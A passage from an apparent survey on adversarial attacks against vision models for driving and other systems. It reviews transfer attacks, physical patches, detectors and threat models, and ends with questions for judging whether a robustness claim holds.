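Attacks do not always transfer well between models that share a backbone. Perturbations from Mask2Former leave the Swin-T detector with 22.4%, so they are less effective than those from the ResNet-50 Mask R-CNN, which leave it with less. Mask2Former is hard to attack even directly, so its perturbations may be poor. The perturbation budget of 16/255 is also four times the usual one on ImageNet, and transfer would probably be weaker at 4/255.

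Semantic segmentation models seem to share fewer weaknesses, but the poor transfer of attacks between them may be due more to the attacks than to the models. He, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Transferable Attack for Semantic Segmentation*, found that PGD and FGSM perturbations transfer poorly between architectures. In one Cityscapes example, a perturbation that ruins DeepLabV3's output has little effect on DeepLabV3+, a later version of the same design. They compare this to overfitting, because the attacker fits the perturbation too closely to one network. They improved transfer by borrowing methods developed for ImageNet classifiers, such as randomly resizing and padding the image at each step, smoothing the gradient, and adding momentum to keep the attack's direction steadier.

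Chen and colleagues use the imperfect transfer as a defence. Even when a perturbation harms both a detector and a segmentation model, the two usually make different mistakes, so a system can run both and raise an alarm when the objects they report don't match. In all 30 pairs they tested, the area under the ROC curve was above 85%, which means that a randomly chosen attacked image looked less consistent than a randomly chosen clean one more than 85% of the time. Each perturbation targeted only one of the models. An attacker who knows about the check could try to make both models report the same false objects, which would be a harder test of the defence.

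### Does training on several tasks add robustness?

Many driving systems use one backbone for several tasks at once, and researchers disagree about whether this makes the backbone harder to attack. The argument in favour starts from an attacker who wants to damage every task. Suppose there are $M$ tasks, and the gradients $g_1,\dots,g_M$ of their losses all have the same length $\lVert g\rVert_2$ but point in unrelated (orthogonal) directions. The gradient of the average loss then has the length

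$$\left\lVert \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} g_i\right\rVert_2=\frac{\lVert g\rVert_2}{\sqrt{M}}$$

With four tasks, the gradient of the average loss is half as long as the gradient for a single task, so a small ℓ2 perturbation raises the loss half as much.

But an attacker doesn't have to damage every task. One who only wants a car to miss pedestrians can follow the gradient of the detection loss alone, and the averaging doesn't prevent that. Unrelated gradients also help less than they seem to. In Zhang and Wang's tests, the gradients of a detector's two losses often pointed in different directions, yet attacking either loss alone damaged both outputs.

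Chen and colleagues suggest that separate backbones may be safer than a shared one, which fits their transfer results. They also cite earlier work in which additional tasks could slow training and lower clean performance, and they say that which combination is least vulnerable remains an open question. Their experiments don't settle it, because each of their models performs a single task.

To test directly whether an extra task improves robustness, one could train the same backbone on the same images with and without that task, then attack only the main task, using several strong attacks and perturbation budgets. If the extra task helped only when the attacker maximised the average loss across tasks, the apparent robustness would come from the choice of attack. So far, there is stronger evidence that tasks share weaknesses through a common backbone than that they protect each other.

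## From a benchmark score to the security of a deployed system

A benchmark score covers only some of the steps in attacking a deployed system. In most of the experiments so far, the evaluator computed a perturbation with the model's weights and fed the altered image straight into the network. A real attacker also has to obtain a suitable model, deliver the perturbation through a camera or an upload, and make the wrong output cause harm.

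| Result | What follows | What does not follow |
|---|---|---|
| A white-box attack succeeds | A harmful input exists within the budget | An attacker could find it without the weights, or deliver it |
| A white-box attack fails | This attack, with these settings, found nothing | The model is safe, or hard to attack |
| A transfer attack succeeds | An attacker can find a harmful input without the target's weights | The attacker could deliver it |
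| A printed patch fails | This patch failed under these conditions | Every patch would fail |

A model that withstands one attack may still be easy to attack. In Halmosi and colleagues' tests, a DDC-AT model withstood one version of DAG but failed against an attack using plain cross-entropy, which takes no special skill to run.

### Do attackers need small perturbations?

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, argued that the usual rules, a random test image and a small norm, match few real attackers. They sorted attackers by what they are free to submit:

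| What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|
| A change that nobody can notice | none found |
| Any change that preserves the content | streaming a pirated boxing match past a copyright filter |
| Anything that does not look suspicious | getting past face recognition and guards in disguise |
| Anything that carries a given payload | spam and malware |
| Anything at all | unlocking a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

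"Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research" looked for a real product that someone would want to attack using only invisible changes, and found no convincing example. Stealth often helps an attacker, but if an invisible change fails, the attacker can try a visible one. For example, someone streaming a pirated match can crop the picture to avoid detection, because viewers will tolerate it.

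Papers on defences often mention altered stop signs as a threat to self-driving cars. Gilmer and colleagues reply that an attacker could knock the sign over or put a bag on it, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works against any model. The car's designers have to plan for missing signs anyway, because signs also blow over in the wind.

A norm is also a poor measure of what people notice. Shifting an image sideways by one pixel is hard to see but usually far exceeds the budget.

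Gilmer and colleagues also describe a "test set attack", in which the attacker changes nothing and simply submits ordinary images until the model gets one wrong. A defence that lowers clean accuracy makes this easier. The adversarially trained ResNet-50 on RobustBench misclassifies 36.0% of unaltered ImageNet images, compared with 23.5% for the ordinary one. Whether the defence is worth this loss depends on how often attacks occur. If a share $p$ of all images is attacked with AutoAttack at 4/255, the two models are equally accurate when

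$$76.52\,(1-p)=64.02\,(1-p)+34.96\,p$$

The ordinary model's side of the equation has no term for attacked images because the model gets all of them wrong. The solution is $p=0.26$, so the defence is worth using only if more than about a quarter of the images are attacked. If an error under attack does ten times as much harm as an ordinary error, the threshold drops to 3.5%. In a similar comparison that Gilmer and colleagues reproduce, one defended model outperforms the undefended one once attacks make up 7.1% of cases, and another defended model is never the best choice.

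They also tested whether robustness to small changes carries over to larger ones. They took Mądry and colleagues' defence for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and changed only background pixels, by any amount. The digits stayed readable, but the model's accuracy fell to 0%. Drawing a line across the image at a random angle also fooled the model, after a median of six tries and without access to its weights.

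### Two defences of the small-norm test

Ian Goodfellow, one of the paper's co-authors, disagreed with part of it and wrote a separate subsection. He argues that the error rate on ordinary test images is not a good guide to security either. It also matters whether an attacker can find errors easily, repeat them reliably and reuse them on other models. FGSM perturbations are a tiny fraction of all possible perturbations, but an attacker can compute one in a single step.

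He also defends small perturbations as a subject for basic research, which may help security later. They are practical as a scientific measure because an evaluator can assume that a slightly altered photograph keeps its original label, and can therefore score millions of such images automatically. After larger changes, someone would have to check what each image shows. Gilmer and colleagues write that Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy originally meant the small-perturbation test as a toy problem whose solution might carry over to other problems. By 2018 the best solutions mostly optimised the test score and did not seem to carry over to other kinds of attack.

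The other defence of a white-box benchmark is that it approximates the worst any attacker could do within the budget. This reasoning is sound, but many real attackers know less about the model and can make larger changes. Someone with a sticker has no access to the weights but can change pixels by more than 4 brightness levels. High robust accuracy therefore doesn't limit the damage a sticker could do, and a sticker may still fail against a model with low robust accuracy.

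Robustness to small-norm perturbations is best treated as a measurement of the model. It becomes evidence about security when someone can identify an attacker whose options are similar to the perturbations the benchmark allows.

### Do attackers compute gradients?

For *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, and found no incident that involved adversarial examples or gradients. They also studied data that a security company gave them from a commercial phishing detector, which uses deep learning to recognise fake websites. In July 2022 the detector was uncertain about some 9,000 pages. Most were unlike anything in its training data, and in a small sample of the rest, the researchers found tricks that have been known for decades.

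PromptRiskDB, an unofficial catalogue of attacks on AI systems, describes a similar case. The attackers edited company logos by hand, for example by blurring, cropping or stretching them. The edits fooled the model that compares logos, but other parts of the system still caught the pages.

Apruzzese and colleagues attribute the pattern to cost, since an attacker picks the cheapest method that works. Researchers usually measure cost by counting queries to the model, which leaves out human labour. In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector, the winning team needed only 320 queries but submitted its solution last, while the third-placed team used 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied on their knowledge of phishing. Of 88 papers on adversarial machine learning at the four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, only three gave a cost in money, and none of those figures included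 labour.

This is good evidence about phishing but weaker evidence about cameras on roads. An incident database contains only what people notice and report, and a successful invisible perturbation might look like an ordinary malfunction. When Apruzzese and colleagues ask whether real attackers compute gradients, they answer, "We cannot prove it (yet)". The cost argument could weaken if software takes over more of the expert's work.

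*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) still cites their finding for systems that detect network intrusions. It adds that outsiders normally can't access such a system's gradients or query it.

### Changing one part of a street to corrupt another

Someone who can't alter a car's camera image might still alter the street. Nakka and Salzmann tested a digital version of this on Cityscapes. They perturbed only static parts of the scene, such as road and buildings, and tried to make the model relabel moving objects, such as cars and people, as the nearest background class. They then required a minimum distance between the perturbed pixels and any moving object. The table gives the share of moving-object pixels that received the attacker's label under the ℓ∞ attack, in percent:

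| Network | Clean mIoU | No minimum distance | 50 pixels | 100 pixels | 150 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCN | 66 | 64 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| DRN | 64 | 86 | 22 | 3 | 1 |
| DANet | 67 | 90 | 81 | 43 | 10 |
| PSANet | 72 | 90 | 71 | 65 | 47 |
| PSPNet | 73 | 90 | 73 | 60 | 23 |

The attack stopped once it reached 90%, so the highest scores could have been higher. FCN, an early design, labels each pixel mainly from its surroundings, while the other networks also use more distant parts of the image. That context improves segmentation but also lets a distant perturbation affect the result. Nakka and Salzmann conclude that more accurate networks are more vulnerable, but the use of context seems to matter more than accuracy, because DRN is slightly less accurate than FCN and yet easier to attack.

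They also used 100 images to compute a single patch for the centre of every image, and tested it on the other 400. A patch covering 2.3% of the image changed the predicted class of 60% of pixels for PSANet, 11% for PSPNet and 4% for FCN. The patch changed colour values by up to 30% of the brightness range, or about 76 levels, so it was not subtle.

Nakka and Salzmann added every perturbation digitally, so their experiments don't establish their suggestion that a small sticker could make cars and pedestrians disappear from a network's output. A printed sticker also has to work from different distances and angles, in changing light and through a camera.

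### From digital patches to a printed billboard

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation for Autonomous Driving* (2022), Nesti, Rossolini and colleagues optimised adversarial patches on 250 Cityscapes training images and tested them on the 500 validation images. They then placed patches on billboards in CARLA, a driving simulator, and printed one on a real billboard, which they photographed outdoors. They optimised only some of the patches to work under varying viewpoints and lighting.

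| Patch | Cityscapes images | Simulator | Outdoors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not optimised for varying conditions | stronger effect | no effect | – |
| Optimised for varying conditions | weaker effect | limited effect | limited effect |

Of the two kinds of patch, the one that did more damage to Cityscapes images had no effect in a three-dimensional scene, so their ranking on the benchmark was wrong for physical attacks. Nesti and colleagues conclude that the weak results outside the benchmark cast doubt on whether attacks on driving segmentation matter in practice.

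That conclusion is reasonable for the patches they tried, but someone else may design a more effective one. They also measured the damage with mIoU and mean accuracy per class, which may barely fall even if a patch erases a pedestrian from the predicted segmentation.

*On the Real-World Adversarial Robustness of Real-Time Semantic Segmentation Models* (Rossolini, Nesti and colleagues, 2022) extended the work to targeted attacks and to several patches at once. Two patches did more damage than one, but the wrong predictions often stayed close to the patch, in both digital and real-world tests. A billboard that causes errors only on the wall behind it is much less of a threat than one that makes the model miss a pedestrian on the road.

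Nakka and Salzmann's attacks may affect distant parts of an image partly because of the networks they chose. Rossolini and colleagues tested ICNet, DDRNet and BiSeNet, which are fast enough for use in a car, and suspect that the elaborate modules of slower networks are easier to exploit. Network design could therefore matter as much as whether an attack is digital or physical. *Cross-Model Transferability of Adversarial Patches in Real-time Segmentation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) also found that the damage stayed local in convolutional networks but not in vision transformers. In the same study, patches made for one model had little effect on others, which is a serious obstacle for an attacker who doesn't know which model a car uses.

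Physical attacks on segmentation can work under easier conditions, such as scenes much simpler than a street. *On the Feasibility and Generality of Patch-based Adversarial Attacks on Semantic Segmentation* (2022) describes a patch that was computed in simulation, printed and attached to a real cylinder, which the model then labelled as a cube. The researchers photographed ten arrangements of simple shapes from ten views each.

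Rossolini and colleagues also object to treating whole-image perturbations as a threat to cars. An attacker who can change the camera's digital image already controls part of the system and probably has more effective options than a subtle perturbation. The objection doesn't apply to services where users upload their own files, because there the attacker supplies the image.

### Robust models as sources of attacks

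For a transfer attack, the attacker has to choose a source model, and an adversarially trained one may be the best choice. In December 2025 Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa, in *Defense That Attacks*, compared ordinary and adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers as sources of transfer attacks. They computed perturbations for 2,000 images on four small models of each kind, then tried them on eight larger models of each kind. The table gives the targets' average accuracy in percent, so lower numbers mean stronger attacks:

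| Source of the perturbations | Adversarially trained targets | Ordinary targets |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained models | 13.2 | 26.6 |
| Ordinary models | 48.1 | 32.9 |

Robust source models produce stronger attacks than ordinary ones on both ordinary and robust targets, and the difference is much larger for robust targets. Awad and colleagues attribute this to the features the models learn. In their ostrich example, the ordinary model relies on feather texture and patches of background, while the robust one relies on the head, body and legs. Other models probably use these larger features too, so a perturbation that disrupts them works on more models. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on example images rather than an experiment that changes the features.

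The attack budget was 16/255, four times the usual 4/255 on ImageNet and eight times the 2/255 that Awad and colleagues used in training. Their robust models were also fairly weak. Their ResNet-50 kept 13.2% accuracy under 20 steps of PGD at 4/255, while the ResNet-50 on RobustBench kept 35.0% under the stronger AutoAttack. The results therefore don't show whether the effect is as large at 4/255 or for the most robust current models.

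If it is, making one model more robust can increase the risk to other models, but only if its developers publish the weights. An attacker can download such weights from RobustBench, just as researchers do.

The robust targets keep 48% accuracy against perturbations from ordinary models, but only 13% against perturbations from robust models. A transfer test of a robust model should therefore include robust source models.

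### What surrounds a deployed model

ImageNet, VOC and Cityscapes evaluations score a model on one still image at a time. A self-driving car processes a stream of frames, may combine its cameras with other sensors, and uses the results to plan its movements. Each of these steps can correct an error or pass it on.

An attack that works in one frame may fail in the next, and tracking software can follow an object through a few missed detections. But tracking can also prolong an error. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 500 papers on robots and vehicles, describes an attack that disturbs only a few frames but makes the tracker lose an object for much longer. The survey also lists the fragility of systems that combine several sensors as one of the field's overlooked problems. Adding a second sensor therefore does not guarantee protection, though a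 printed patch designed for a camera has no obvious way to fool a radar.

The survey's table of attacks on visual perception lists 29 attacks, 14 of them physical, and none of the physical ones used VOC or Cityscapes. Five digital attacks did, and two of those also used a robot or driving simulator. The table is incomplete, since it omits Nesti and colleagues' billboard attack. Many of the physical attacks were tested in simulators or on real-world recordings, and the targets are single components, such as a detector or a tracker. One of the most recent, from 2025, attacks a tracker in the CARLA simulator.

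To test the whole driving system in a simulator, rather than one component, the evaluator has to let the car's decisions determine what its cameras see next, and count collisions or missed stops. The car should drive the same route with the adversarial patch, with a random patch of the same size and with no patch, because any large, colourful poster might confuse the model a little. Nesti and colleagues compared their patches with random ones, but they scored the segmentation rather than the driving.

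Benchmarks are starting to cover at least the part of the problem that involves changes confined to one area of an image. *Benchmarking the spatial robustness of DNNs via natural and adversarial localized corruptions* (Marchiori Pietrosanti, Rossolini and colleagues, 2026) evaluates segmentation of driving scenes under such changes.

Outside driving, many systems have several layers of defence. According to Apruzzese and colleagues, Facebook's spam filter first blocks large-scale attacks, including those that send many queries. Only a few cases reach the deep-learning models in the bottom layer, and the system delays its response, so an attacker can't easily tell which attempt worked. The robust accuracy of one of these models would be a poor predictor of how much spam gets through.

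A system can also include a detector that flags attacked images. In *Uncertainty-Based Detection of Adversarial Attacks in Semantic Segmentation*, Maag and Fischer (2023) built one that uses the segmentation model's uncertainty across the image, which tends to change under attack. On Cityscapes and VOC, its average detection accuracy was as high as 100%, including for kinds of attack not in its training data. But they assume that the attacker knows everything about the segmentation model and either doesn't know the detector or doesn't try to fool it. An attacker who knows the detector can look for perturbations that fool both, so the 100% does not apply to a white-box attack on the whole system.

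Detectors can also fail when the attack covers a smaller area. Nakka and Salzmann tested an earlier detector that compares predictions from overlapping parts of the image. For PSANet, that detector's area under the ROC curve was 0.90 when the perturbation covered the whole image, but 0.50, no better than guessing, when it covered a few small patches. Their own detector, which examines the network's internal features, scored 1.00 in both cases. They didn't test it against an attacker trying to evade it.

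False alarms are a further problem. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of ordinary frames and a camera delivers ten frames per second, the car gets six false alarms a minute. Detection accuracy on a test set with many attacked images does not show whether a driver or a planning system could tolerate that rate.

### Questions to ask of a robustness claim

- Who is the attacker, what do they want, and is there a cheaper way to get it?
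- What may the attacker change? The limit should come from the application, or the claim should be about the model only.
- What does the attacker know? If the system includes a detector or another defence, did the evaluators attack that too?
- Did they use several kinds of attack, and did the scores stop falling when they added steps?
- If they used transfer attacks, were some of the source models adversarially trained?
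- How much clean accuracy does the defence cost, and how common would attacks have to be to justify it?
- Which objects does the model lose under attack, and would the score reveal the loss of a small one?
- Did the evaluators test the version that people will use, with its real camera, image size and other sensors, and did they measure what the system did?
- Can someone else download the weights and repeat the attack?

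Sharawy, Nakshbandi and Grigorescu (2026), in *Detection of Adversarial Attacks in Robotic Perception*, claim that their detector is effective across various attacks and supports secure autonomous systems. Their attack results cover only single-step FGSM, at budgets of 5 to 26 brightness levels, and measure the damage to segmentation rather than the share of attacked images the detector catches. They describe the larger of their two detector networks as stable, but its validation accuracy jumps from 0.3 to 0.7 between consecutive rounds of training. They acknowledge that attackers can bypass many detectors by adapting to them, yet report no such attack on their own detector. The experiments use still images and no robot. The paper therefore confirms that FGSM damages segmentation but provides almost no evidence that the detector would protect a robot.
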